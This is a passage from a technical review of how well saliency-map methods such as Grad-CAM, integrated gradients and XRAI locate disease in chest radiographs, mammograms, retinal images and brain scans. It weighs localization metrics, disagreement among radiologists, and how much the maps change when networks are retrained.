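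The coarse grid of Grad-CAM maps may explain much of the low IoU for thin objects. On a large radiograph, a tube might be 15 pixels wide while each cell of a 14 by 14 map is 143 pixels across. The best such a map can do is highlight exactly the cells that the tube runs through. The tube would still fill only about a tenth of the highlighted area, so the IoU would be about 0.10. A low IoU for a thin object is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the wrong thing.

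Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM localized better when the classifier was more confident. This suggests that strong predictions tend to rest on the visible finding. But it also means that the map is more likely to point away from the finding when the classifier is unsure, which is when a doctor has most use for help.

Grad-CAM had a higher mIoU than the human benchmark for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation. Neither finding has a sharp border, so the benchmark radiologists may have drawn it in a different place from the radiologists who drew the reference. That would lower their IoU, and a broad blob in the right area could then score higher. The result therefore does not show that Grad-CAM locates these findings better than radiologists do.

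### How the score picks the winner

In CheXlocalize, which saliency method did better on pneumothorax depended on the metric. Integrated gradients had a hit rate of 0.801, about twice Grad-CAM's 0.392, but its mIoU was only 0.077, compared with 0.213 for Grad-CAM.

Both results are valid, because a map can have its peak in the right place and still overlap poorly with the expert outline, or the reverse. A pneumothorax often appears as a thin strip along the edge of the lung. If the outline covers 100 pixels, a speckled integrated gradients map might have 8 scattered pixels left after thresholding, all inside the outline. Its peak is a hit, but its IoU is 8/100, or 0.08. A Grad-CAM blob might cover 350 pixels, including 80 of the 100 inside the outline. Its IoU is 80/370, or 0.22, but its peak is in the middle of the blob and can easily miss the strip.

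Those invented figures are close to the real ones. A doctor might want neither map, because the first marks a few correct dots without showing the extent of the collapse, and the second covers most of the pneumothorax but also a good deal of healthy lung.

An oversized region also limits the IoU directly. If a predicted box has $\rho$ times the area of the expert's box, the overlap can never be larger than the expert's box, so:

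$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{1}{\rho} \qquad (\rho \ge 1)$$

Qiu compared the sizes of saliency-map boxes and radiologists' boxes on the NIH collection, using a DenseNet-121. The median Grad-CAM box was 2.80 times as large as the radiologist's, which caps its IoU at 0.36. The median box from class activation mapping was 5.92 times as large, which caps its IoU at 0.17, so it would fail a test that required an IoU of 0.25 even if its centre were exactly right.

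The two methods probably differ because they treat negative values differently, even though on a network like this they add up the same feature maps with the same weights. Take three cells with values of −1, 0 and 1. If the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1, the middle cell becomes 0.5 and exceeds a threshold of 0.4. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero first, so the middle cell stays at 0 and is excluded. Rescaling therefore highlights two cells and Grad-CAM only one, although the network's evidence is the same.

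Qiu found that changing either the threshold or the rule for turning a highlighted region into a box could change a result by more than most of the improvements reported for new methods. Papers rarely state either choice. The samples are also small, with between 79 and 180 boxes for each finding in the NIH collection, so chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.054 in the accuracy for a single finding. When a paper reports localizing a few points better than another paper, the difference may well come from these choices or from chance.

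The evidence comparing maps with radiologists is stronger than the evidence for ranking saliency methods, at least in CheXlocalize, where Grad-CAM scored below radiologists on two metrics that reward different things. Arun and colleagues found XRAI ahead on AUPRC, whereas Saporta and colleagues found Grad-CAM generally best, and the pneumothorax figures show how easily that order can change.

### When radiologists disagree

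Any score that uses an expert annotation is affected by the expert's uncertainty. Suppose two radiologists agree on the centre of a round opacity, but one draws a circle with a radius 20 per cent larger than the other's. The larger circle has 1.44 times the area, so a map that matched the smaller circle exactly would have an IoU of only 0.69 with the larger one, even though the difference might have no clinical importance.

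This problem also affects the hit rate, but less, because the hit rate ignores borders. On the nine findings in CheXlocalize other than support devices, the benchmark radiologists averaged a hit rate of 80.1 per cent. About one time in five, the point a radiologist chose as most representative lay outside the area that the two reference radiologists had outlined. A map's hit rate should therefore be compared with 80.1 per cent, not 100.

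How much experts agree depends on the finding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), radiologists rated the accuracy of reference boxes and accepted every box for cardiomegaly. For edema, which is fluid spread through the lung tissue, no rater accepted more than one box in any sample. Edema is harder to box because it can appear as a haze across both lungs, without the clear outline that a heart has. If the boxes for edema are wrong, a saliency map's low score against them is weak evidence that the map is inaccurate.

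Radiologists may even disagree about whether there is anything to locate. In the same study, three radiologists read 80 radiographs that all contained the finding in question, and reported it in 81, 74 and 59 per cent of them. The choice of cases depended on how four AI systems had answered, so these were not typical radiographs, but the difference between the readers is still large.

Many older localization scores are based on weaker evidence than CheXlocalize provides. Qiu notes that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in the NIH collection after seeing the keyword that software had extracted from the report. The radiologist therefore knew what to look for, and no second reader drew boxes for comparison.

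In CheXlocalize, the benchmark radiologists were scored against the same reference as the saliency maps, so ambiguity in the reference doesn't explain why the maps scored lower. Where the radiologists scored well and the map scored badly, the reference was clear enough for people to match. Disagreement among radiologists could still explain why a map scores 0.5 rather than 0.9 on some findings.

### Newer networks and other hospitals

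Chapagai and colleagues measured hit rates at three sites in 2026. They trained two classifiers on NIH radiographs and tested them on unseen NIH patients, on Stanford radiographs from CheXlocalize, and on radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi. One classifier was a DenseNet-121, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches (here 20 by 20) and repeatedly exchanges information between them.

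On 520 findings from Stanford that a separate group of radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The radiologists' rate is higher than the 80.1 per cent above mainly because Chapagai and colleagues pooled all the cases and used a narrower set of findings. Four years after the study by Saporta and colleagues, a standard network with Grad-CAM still located findings much less accurately than radiologists did.

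Across all the annotated findings at each site, the hit rates were lower still.

| Hit rate of Grad-CAM | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.327 |
| Vision transformer | 0.188 | 0.368 | 0.224 |

Although the maps landed on the finding less often in Hanoi than at the NIH, the DenseNet's average AUROC on the ten findings that could be compared rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The AUROC probably rose because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH ones. Some of the fall in hit rate must come from differences between the findings annotated at the two sites.

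The mix of findings matters because results vary widely between them. The peak of the DenseNet's map was inside the box for 96.4 per cent of enlarged hearts at the NIH but for only 5.3 per cent of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi, so an average would be misleading about both. Qiu's result with a fixed box also makes the success with hearts less impressive.

Chapagai and colleagues found that the DenseNet's maps at Stanford located findings more accurately when the model had flagged them, consistent with the earlier link between confidence and localization. Its hit rate was 0.687 for flagged findings, compared with 0.541 for all annotated findings. The transformer's hit rate instead fell to 0.151 for flagged findings. Depending on the site, between 21 and 51 per cent of the transformer's maps for flagged findings were less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would have been.

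Chapagai and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM explains this transformer poorly. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose last feature maps preserve spatial position, and the transformer has no final step that averages over positions. Grad-CAM's hit rates may therefore be low because the method does not suit the network, so they do not show that the transformer relied on the wrong parts of the image.

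In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks produce better maps, as they might if they learned cleaner concepts. They compared 11 networks, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million, on two collections of chest radiographs, one of COVID-19 and one of pneumothorax, and on photographs of pets. They trained every network three times and computed five kinds of map.

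One of their scores takes the highest-ranked pixels of the map, as many as there are in the expert outline, and counts what share of them lies inside it. If $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest pixels and $G$ is the outline, which also contains $K$ pixels, the score is:

$$\text{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{|G|}$$

This is called relevance rank accuracy. It needs no threshold, and its chance level, the score expected from a random ranking, is the share of the image inside the outline.

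Of 90 statistical comparisons between network sizes, 48 found no significant difference. In 31, a smaller network matched or beat the largest one in its family, and the largest did better in only 11. Most of the significant differences were small. Pretraining on other images did not reliably help either. Pretrained networks scored higher in 15 of 60 comparisons, and networks trained from scratch matched or beat them in another 15.

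In the pneumothorax collection, the maps scored low even though the classifiers had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.87. The maps' relevance rank accuracy was between 0.009 and 0.033, and chance is about 0.014 because the outlines cover 1.4 per cent of the image on average. By the same reasoning, the lowest AUPRC that Arun and colleagues reported for pneumothorax, 0.024, was probably not far above chance.

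For COVID-19, the classifiers were almost perfect, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more, but their saliency maps scored between 0.195 and 0.377. Chance is about 0.18, so some maps were hardly better than random.

The grid again explains part of this. After Cedro and Chlebus shrank the radiographs to 224 by 224 pixels, the average pneumothorax outline covered 709 pixels. A convolutional network of this kind ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. The average outline therefore covers less area than one cell of a Grad-CAM map, and a thin strip along the edge of the lung would fill only a small part of each cell it crossed. Plain gradients and integrated gradients work on individual pixels, so they do not have this limitation, but they did almost as badly. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may have relied on something outside the outlines.

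The study's test of network size is narrow. The networks learned each task from a few thousand radiographs, and the largest transformer classified pneumothorax worse than the small ResNet-18, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.86. The results show that a hospital with a modest collection of radiographs cannot count on a bigger network to produce better maps. They may not hold for a very large network trained on millions of radiographs.

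### Models that read text

Much recent work uses models that handle both images and language. One family, CLIP-style models, learns from images paired with text, such as radiographs with their reports. The model converts an image and a phrase into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. To get a map for "pneumothorax", researchers can measure how closely each region of the image matches the word, or use the model's attention weights, which control how much each region contributes when the model combines information.

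*XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models on seven collections of chest radiographs, covering 36 findings and 12,601 cases. None of the models was trained specifically for the individual tasks. The best model, CARZero, had a hit rate of 83.7 per cent for pneumonia but only 5.6 per cent for pneumothorax. On CheXlocalize it averaged 33.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the original CLIP, which was trained on ordinary pictures from the web.

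The models did worst on small and diffuse findings, as Grad-CAM had. Overlap was also low, even though Luo and colleagues used the best threshold for each model. CARZero's IoU was 36.5 per cent for pneumonia and 15.5 per cent on CheXlocalize. A hospital would have to fix the threshold beforehand, so it could expect somewhat lower overlap.

Luo and colleagues found that models that classified better also had higher hit rates, and that classification performance accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in hit rate. Some of these models barely recognise chest disease, and a model that doesn't recognise a finding can hardly locate it. Among models that already classify well, classification performance is a much weaker guide to whether the map will highlight the right place. The correlation is therefore compatible with the results for COVID-19 and support devices, where classification was excellent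 but localization was poor.

In *Cross-modal triage network*, Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) trained a system to sort radiographs by urgency using both the image and the doctor's stated reason for requesting it. The text guides the system's attention, and the attention weights form the map. A radiologist graded 116 of these maps and found 54.3 per cent clinically acceptable. Another 26.7 per cent highlighted something unrelated to the disease, mostly hardware such as pacemaker leads.

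Only one radiologist did the grading, so it is unknown how much another would have agreed. A more serious concern is that the map for the urgency rating shows which parts of the image the system used, but the system hardly needed the image for that rating. On validation data, a version given only the text agreed with the urgency labels about as well as the full system did, scoring 0.908 against 0.909 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A version given only the image scored 0.395.

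General-purpose language models that accept images can simply be asked where a finding is. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Diagnosis* with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 and with MedGemma, a smaller Google model adapted to medicine. They laid an 8 by 8 grid over each CheXlocalize radiograph, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell that best represented it. An answer usually counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the radiologists' outline. In a second round, they first showed the model three worked examples.

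| Average hit rate over nine findings | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% | |
| Grad-CAM on a trained classifier | 59.9% | |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Random cell | 11.9% | |

The figures for the radiologists and Grad-CAM come from Saporta and colleagues, who scored single points rather than cells, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. Gosai and colleagues ran GPT-5 within a month of its release in August 2025, and more recent models may do better. Even so, this general model came within about ten percentage points of a network trained on radiographs from the same hospital.

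Some of that success came from choosing the usual location of a finding. GPT-4 reached 89.1 per cent on cardiomegaly by consistently choosing cells near the centre of the image. It also tended to choose a central cell for edema, which often put its answer on the heart instead of the lungs. MedGemma was worse. At its most predictable setting, 96.7 per cent of its answers fell in the same two cells. Like the averaged picture that Arun and colleagues used as a baseline, these answers depend on the name of the finding and hardly at all on the patient.

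GPT-5's answers varied more from patient to patient and followed the real distribution of disease more closely. A radiologist who reviewed the misses judged that 6.3 per cent of GPT-5's answers were in a place where the finding could not occur, compared with 18.0 per cent for GPT-4 and 29.9 per cent for MedGemma. But the models still made gross errors. On one radiograph, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 placed a pneumothorax in the shoulder.

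Smaller open models were no better at drawing boxes in early 2026. *MedMO* (2026) presents a family of models trained for medical images and reports that the best one reached an IoU of 15.9 per cent on NIH radiographs. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size, reached 16.4 per cent, and Fleming-VL-8B, another medical model, scored zero. A box would score about 16 per cent if it enclosed the whole correct box but had six times its area.

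A saliency map is also meant to explain a diagnosis the model has made, whereas Gosai and colleagues told the models the diagnosis and asked only for its location. Even a model that pointed as well as a radiologist might base its own diagnosis on some other part of the image.

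## How well the maps find disease in other kinds of image

In most tests on images of bones, breasts, eyes and brains, saliency maps also matched expert annotations poorly. The better scores mostly came from images cropped close to the lesion, or from scoring rules that allowed small errors of position. Maps might have been expected to do better on images where disease stands out more clearly than on a chest radiograph, in which ribs, heart and blood vessels overlap and many findings fade gradually into healthy tissue.

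### Bones of the arm and hand

Fractures and metal implants have sharper edges than most chest findings. In a 2022 conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the four criteria of Arun and colleagues to MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 radiographs of the upper limb. They trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 networks to recognise abnormal images. Three musculoskeletal radiologists then drew boxes around the abnormalities on 638 test images, and the pixels that most of them included became the reference.

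The abstract calls the localization of all six saliency methods "reasonable", with AUROCs from 0.755 for Grad-CAM to 0.863 for XRAI. The full paper, *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024), uses AUPRC and compares the maps with radiologists. SmoothGrad scored lowest at 0.438 and XRAI highest at 0.590, while the radiologists averaged 0.816. The maps look worse on AUPRC because it penalises spill-over onto healthy bone more than AUROC does. The radiologists' average is probably a little high, since their own boxes made up the reference.

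XRAI's score of 0.590 is higher than its scores for pneumonia and pneumothorax on chest radiographs. The comparison is rough because large annotations raise the score expected by chance, and some MURA abnormalities are large. For example, an external fixator, a metal frame that holds broken bones in place, can take up much of an image of a hand.

For the other three criteria, the abstract names the methods that passed each test. The full paper names those that passed the randomization test.

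| | Repeatability (2022) | Reproducibility (2022) | Randomization test (2022) | Randomization test (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

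Integrated gradients passed all three of these tests in 2022. Yet Venkatesh and colleagues reported that no method met all four criteria, so integrated gradients must have failed on localization, where a "reasonable" result was evidently not enough to pass. The randomization test results for four of the six methods also differed between the abstract and the paper. Whether a method passes seems to depend heavily on the details of the analysis.

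In the full paper, Venkatesh and colleagues measured repeatability and reproducibility by IoU and compared them with the overlap between radiologists, which averaged 0.613. Repeatability ranged from 0.427 for SmoothGrad to 0.551 for integrated gradients, and reproducibility from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI. Every method therefore fell short of the radiologists on repeatability, reproducibility and localization, three of the four criteria. The best repeatability was not far below the radiologists' agreement, but 0.613 is itself a modest overlap.

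Few bone image datasets have the annotations needed for such a comparison. As late as October 2026, *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* presented boxes derived from Grad-CAM but could not score them because it had no expert annotations.

### Small lesions in large mammograms

A cancer on a mammogram may be a mass about a centimetre wide or a cluster of calcium specks, each smaller than a millimetre. For *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (2024), Cerekci, Alis and colleagues collected mammograms from 1,496 women with breast cancer and 1,496 without. Three breast radiologists drew boxes around the cancers, guided by the pathology reports. The classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time on a test set of 748 women, half of whom had cancer.

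Cerekci and colleagues counted a map as a hit if its peak fell inside the box or within 15 pixels of it. Even with this tolerance, the hit rate was only 0.41 for Grad-CAM. It was 0.30 for Grad-CAM++, a variant meant to handle several objects in one image, and 0.35 for Eigen-CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the last feature maps. The differences between the three were not statistically significant.

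On chest radiographs, Grad-CAM located findings better when a convolutional classifier had flagged them, but on these mammograms flagging made almost no difference. For cancers that the classifier detected correctly, Grad-CAM's hit rate was still only 0.41, so the brightest point was outside the cancer in about six out of ten of these cases.

Low resolution probably explains part of this. Cerekci and colleagues shrank each image to 512 by 512 pixels, which gives their network, a ResNet50, a final grid of 16 by 16 cells. If a breast 20 centimetres long fills the image, each cell covers about 12.5 millimetres. A one-centimetre mass is smaller than one cell, and a calcium speck is about one pixel wide in the shrunken image.

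Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, ran Grad-CAM on four published AI systems for mammography. Two radiologists had outlined lesions on 370 images from 191 Finnish women with cancer. The measure was the Dice coefficient, which is common in medical imaging and closely related to IoU. For a highlighted region $A$ and a lesion $B$:

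$$D = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{D}{2 - D}$$

The median Dice coefficient ranged from 0.042 to 0.380 across the four systems, which corresponds to a median IoU between 0.02 and 0.23. These figures overstate how well the maps find lesions, because Pertuz and colleagues chose for each lesion the threshold that gave the greatest overlap, which requires already knowing the lesion's outline.

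The system with the lowest overlap was also the best at detecting cancer, with an AUROC of about 0.69. Pertuz and colleagues conclude that successful systems use information from large areas of the breast and not just from the lesion. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because even the best system was mediocre and the other three, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.57, were hardly better than guessing. The developers of those three had reported AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on other patients. The conclusion also assumes that Grad-CAM correctly showed what each system used.

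One of the four, GMIC, produces saliency maps as part of its own calculation, but these maps did not trace lesions closely in its developers' test. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (2020) reports a mean Dice coefficient of 0.325 for malignant lesions and 0.240 for benign ones. In one example, the map for malignancy covered only part of a large cancer.

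*Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection in underserved regions* reports a much more favourable result, with Grad-CAM mainly highlighting the mass in 29 of 34 cases from Palestine. But an earlier stage of the software had already found the mass and cropped the mammogram around it, and the classifier received only the cropped image. This made it easier for the map to highlight the mass by chance. If a mass fills half of the cropped image, a random point will land on it half the time. The outline used to check the maps also came from this earlier stage, not from a radiologist.

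Cropping solves the resolution problem because the whole grid covers the mass and its immediate surroundings. A map of the cropped image could help a developer see which part of a mass the classifier responded to, but it is not evidence that a saliency map can find a mass in a full mammogram.

### Many lesions in one retina

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, often appears as dozens of separate lesions, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and pale deposits called exudates. A classifier can detect the disease by recognising a few of these lesions, while an expert annotation is supposed to include them all.

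Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, tested ten saliency methods on three networks using 81 retinal photographs from India, on which specialists had outlined four types of lesion. They laid a 10 by 10 grid over each photograph and picked the 15 cells with the most disease and the 15 with the highest saliency. The score was the share of cells common to both sets. Each microaneurysm pixel counted about 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel, because microaneurysms matter greatly for early diagnosis but make up only 1 per cent of the lesion pixels.

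On the 54 photographs used for the main comparison, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. Every combination of network and method did significantly better than a random choice of 15 cells, which would score about 0.15. The best combination, Grad-CAM on the VGG16 network, scored 0.48 on the remaining 27 photographs.

This is a better result than most of those for the chest, partly because of how the test was set up. The score does not depend on where in a cell a lesion lies, and each cell is about 45 pixels wide. There are usually several lesions, so a map can miss some and still score fairly well. Van Craenendonck and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on every layer of the network and kept the best layer. With their larger input images, that layer has a 28 by 28 grid, much finer than CheXNet's 7 by 7.

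Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, compared 14 methods on the same 81 photographs and on 52 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans from patients with fluid leaking into the retina. OCT scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They averaged the maps of five networks and measured overlap with a version of the Dice coefficient. Guided backpropagation did consistently well on both kinds of image, but its clear advantage disappeared when the network was EfficientNet, a newer architecture without the rectifiers that the method was designed for.

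The test conditions favoured the maps, because Ayhan and colleagues included only images that all the networks had classified correctly and adjusted the size of the highlighted areas to fit the annotations as well as possible. The maps highlighted small lesions but still almost completely missed some very large haemorrhages. On the OCT scans, they typically marked the boundary of a large pocket of fluid and left the middle unmarked.

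Overlap is much lower when a map highlights only the edge of a lesion and leaves the middle empty. Suppose a round pocket of fluid has a radius of 20 pixels and the map highlights only the outermost 3 pixels. The highlighted ring covers $1 - (17/20)^2$, or 28 per cent, of the pocket, so the IoU is 0.28, even though every highlighted pixel is inside the lesion and a doctor could easily see what the map refers to.

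Ayhan and colleagues also found that the annotations were incomplete. Some maps highlighted haemorrhages that the specialists had not marked. On the OCT scans, the networks also used the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision, which leaking fluid can deform. Ayhan and colleagues replaced image patches with noise, either starting with those the expert had marked or following the order given by a saliency map. At first, the predicted probability of disease fell about equally fast both ways. Once the marked patches were gone, continuing in the expert's order had little effect, but following the map lowered the probability further, so the networks were apparently using signs that the expert had not marked.

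Ayhan and colleagues consider the networks' decisions medically plausible and think such systems could assist doctors. But they advise against using saliency maps to locate lesions, especially when a doctor needs to find all of them.

Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) report in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* that Kermany and colleagues made occlusion maps of OCT scans, and that experts confirmed nearly 95 per cent of the maps identified the most clinically significant area. This is the most favourable figure for eye images, but confirming a finished map is a much easier standard than matching an outline. A map that covers the main lesion, misses two others and spreads over healthy tissue could still pass.

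### Scans in three dimensions

Size errors lower IoU more in a three-dimensional scan than in a flat image. If a highlighted box is twice as wide as the lesion in every direction, it has four times the area in a flat image but eight times the volume in a three-dimensional scan. Even if the box is perfectly centred, its IoU can be at most 0.25 in the flat image and 0.125 in the scan.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) tested 16 saliency methods on MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The network classified each tumour as low-grade or high-grade and was right about 88 per cent of the time. Each patient had four MRI sequences, scans of the same brain at different settings that bring out different tissues.

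Every method had a mean IoU between 0.02 and 0.08. Jin and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total value inside the tumour. This ranged from 0.02 for Grad-CAM to 0.43 for DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the scan with its activity on a baseline. Each sequence has about 8.9 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. If each voxel were a cubic millimetre, a 100-millilitre tumour would fill about 1 per cent of the scan, so an evenly spread map would score about 0.01. By that standard, DeepLIFT concentrated strongly on the tumour, while Grad-CAM was hardly better than an even spread.

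Grad-CAM is also limited to one map for all four sequences, because the network combines them in its first layer and its last feature maps no longer separate them. The six neurosurgeons in the study wanted to know which sequence mattered. One of them spends 90 per cent of the reading time on the sequence taken after an injection of contrast dye.

Jin and colleagues therefore proposed a score that takes the sequences into account:

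$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the tumour on sequence $m$. The weight $\varphi_m$ is the sequence's importance to the network, estimated by erasing the tumour from different combinations of sequences and recording the change in accuracy. DeepLIFT again scored highest, at 0.54, and Grad-CAM lowest, at 0.04. The neurosurgeons' ratings of the maps are a poor guide to which method is best, because they agreed with one another at only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

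Gandomkar and colleagues tested whether radiologists could identify what saliency maps highlight in lung CT scans. They made occlusion maps for an AI tool that detects cancer, hiding one small block of the scan at a time. This means running the network 32,768 times for a scan of 128 voxels in each direction. They asked 36 radiologists to describe the highlighted regions in 20 cases. The radiologists agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 regions.

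Gandomkar and colleagues did not measure overlap, so their result does not show whether the maps were in the right place. The display may also have made the task harder than in practice. It showed the slice with the highest saliency, and on a single slice a blood vessel cut crosswise can look like a small round nodule. Radiologists normally scroll through neighbouring slices to tell the two apart.

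Some tasks have no single region that a map should highlight. For example, a doctor estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand radiograph by looking at many bones together. *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination* argues that Grad-CAM is useful for locating an object against a background but unsatisfactory for this task, where most of the image is relevant. An expert asked to outline the evidence would have to draw around nearly the whole hand, so almost any map that stayed on the hand would count as correct.

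## Whether the maps survive retraining or a change of method

A localization score describes the maps of particular trained networks. Another training run would have produced different networks, because software usually picks the order of the images, and often the starting weights, at random. Developers also retrain their classifiers when they add data or correct a fault, and they choose among a dozen or more saliency methods. In most experiments, an image's map changed noticeably when researchers varied one of these things. The size of the changes is harder to determine because the usual measures of similarity have serious faults. Researchers also disagree about whether the maps or the networks are to blame for the changes.

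### The predictions change too

A saliency map explains a score, so a change in the score can change the map. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained CheXNet 50 times on the same NIH radiographs, with the same settings and the same starting weights, which came from earlier training on everyday photographs. Only the order of the radiographs differed between runs.

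Overall performance varied little between the 50 runs. On 22,433 test radiographs, the AUROC for pleural effusion averaged 0.883, and 48 of the runs fell within a range 0.004 wide. For pneumonia, the average was 0.760 and the range was 0.023 wide.

Predictions for individual patients varied widely between runs. For a given finding on a given radiograph, the highest of the 50 probabilities was typically about 12 times the lowest. Zech and colleagues also ranked each prediction against those for all the other test radiographs. The average gap between a radiograph's lowest and highest predictions was 43 percentile points. One patient's predicted risk of pneumonia was slightly below the median in one run and in the top 5 per cent in another.

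AUROC can hide this because it measures only how often a patient with the disease ranks above a patient without it. Suppose patients A and B have pneumonia and patients C and D do not. From highest risk to lowest, one network ranks them A, C, B, D and another ranks them B, D, A, C. Each network orders three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But patient D moves from the lowest risk to the second highest.

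Doctors are also inconsistent. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists who reread abdominal CT scans disagreed with their own earlier readings 25 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect saliency method would draw different maps for two networks if one gave a patient a high score and the other gave the same patient a low score. Experiments that compare maps between training runs without matching the scores therefore mix changes in the prediction with changes in the explanation.

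### Two networks and one radiograph

Arun and colleagues used SSIM to compare saliency maps from two InceptionV3 networks (repeatability) and from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121 (reproducibility). For reference, they compared two U-Nets for pneumothorax and two RetinaNets for pneumonia.

| SSIM between maps of the same radiograph | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, best method (XRAI) | 0.643 | 0.836 |
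| Repeatability, worst method (SmoothGrad) | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Reproducibility, best method (XRAI) | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Reproducibility, worst method | 0.169 (plain gradients) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Two networks trained on annotations | 0.976 | 0.802 |

For pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM reached the lower threshold of 0.5 for repeatability, and no method reached it for reproducibility. For pneumonia, four of the eight methods reached it for repeatability and three for reproducibility. XRAI's pneumonia maps were more similar to each other than the two RetinaNets' bounding boxes were.

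These numbers depend heavily on how SSIM works. It compares two images $a$ and $b$ one small window at a time and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

$\mu$ is the average brightness within the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two images brighten and darken in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If both windows are flat, the variances and the covariance are close to zero and the second factor becomes $C_2/C_2$, or 1, so two flat areas of equal brightness count as identical.

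Smooth maps score well for this reason, and speckled ones score badly. For example, two SmoothGrad maps might both cover the upper left lung with dots, but with the dots in different places. Their covariance and SSIM would both be near zero, although a doctor would interpret both maps the same way.

Blank areas may also inflate the U-Nets' high score. A U-Net's output is blank wherever it detects no pneumothorax, and in the collection that Cedro and Chlebus used, the average outline covered only 1.4 per cent of the image. Two U-Nets that marked completely separate areas of that size would still agree on about 97 per cent of the pixels, and their SSIM would probably be above 0.9. The reference score is lower for pneumonia, perhaps because the boxes are larger and leave less of the image blank.

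XRAI's segments depend only on the image, so two XRAI maps of the same radiograph share the same possible borders, whichever networks they come from. XRAI's maps also failed the randomization test. Some of XRAI's repeatability may therefore come from the radiograph rather than from anything the two networks have in common.

The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Arun and colleagues chose it as the midpoint between no similarity and identity, but SSIM can fall below zero when one pattern is the reverse of the other, and nothing links 0.5 to a difference a clinician would notice. A better reference would be the similarity between the maps of two different patients, which they used in their randomization test. An SSIM of 0.643 between two networks would be a good result if the maps of different patients scored 0.2, but almost worthless if they scored 0.6.

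The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most salient. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across the two architectures on the same pneumonia collection, ahead of XRAI's. Differences in the networks may also have contributed, since InceptionV3 had an AUROC of 0.98 in that paper and 0.936 in the later study.

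### Telling networks apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, took another approach. They trained logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to look at a saliency map and tell which of two networks it came from. If the two networks' maps are interchangeable, the simple classifier can only guess and will be right half the time. Watson and colleagues converted its accuracy $M$ into a consistency score:

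$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

They averaged this over pairs of networks. A consistency of 1 means the classifier was guessing, and 0 means it identified every map correctly.

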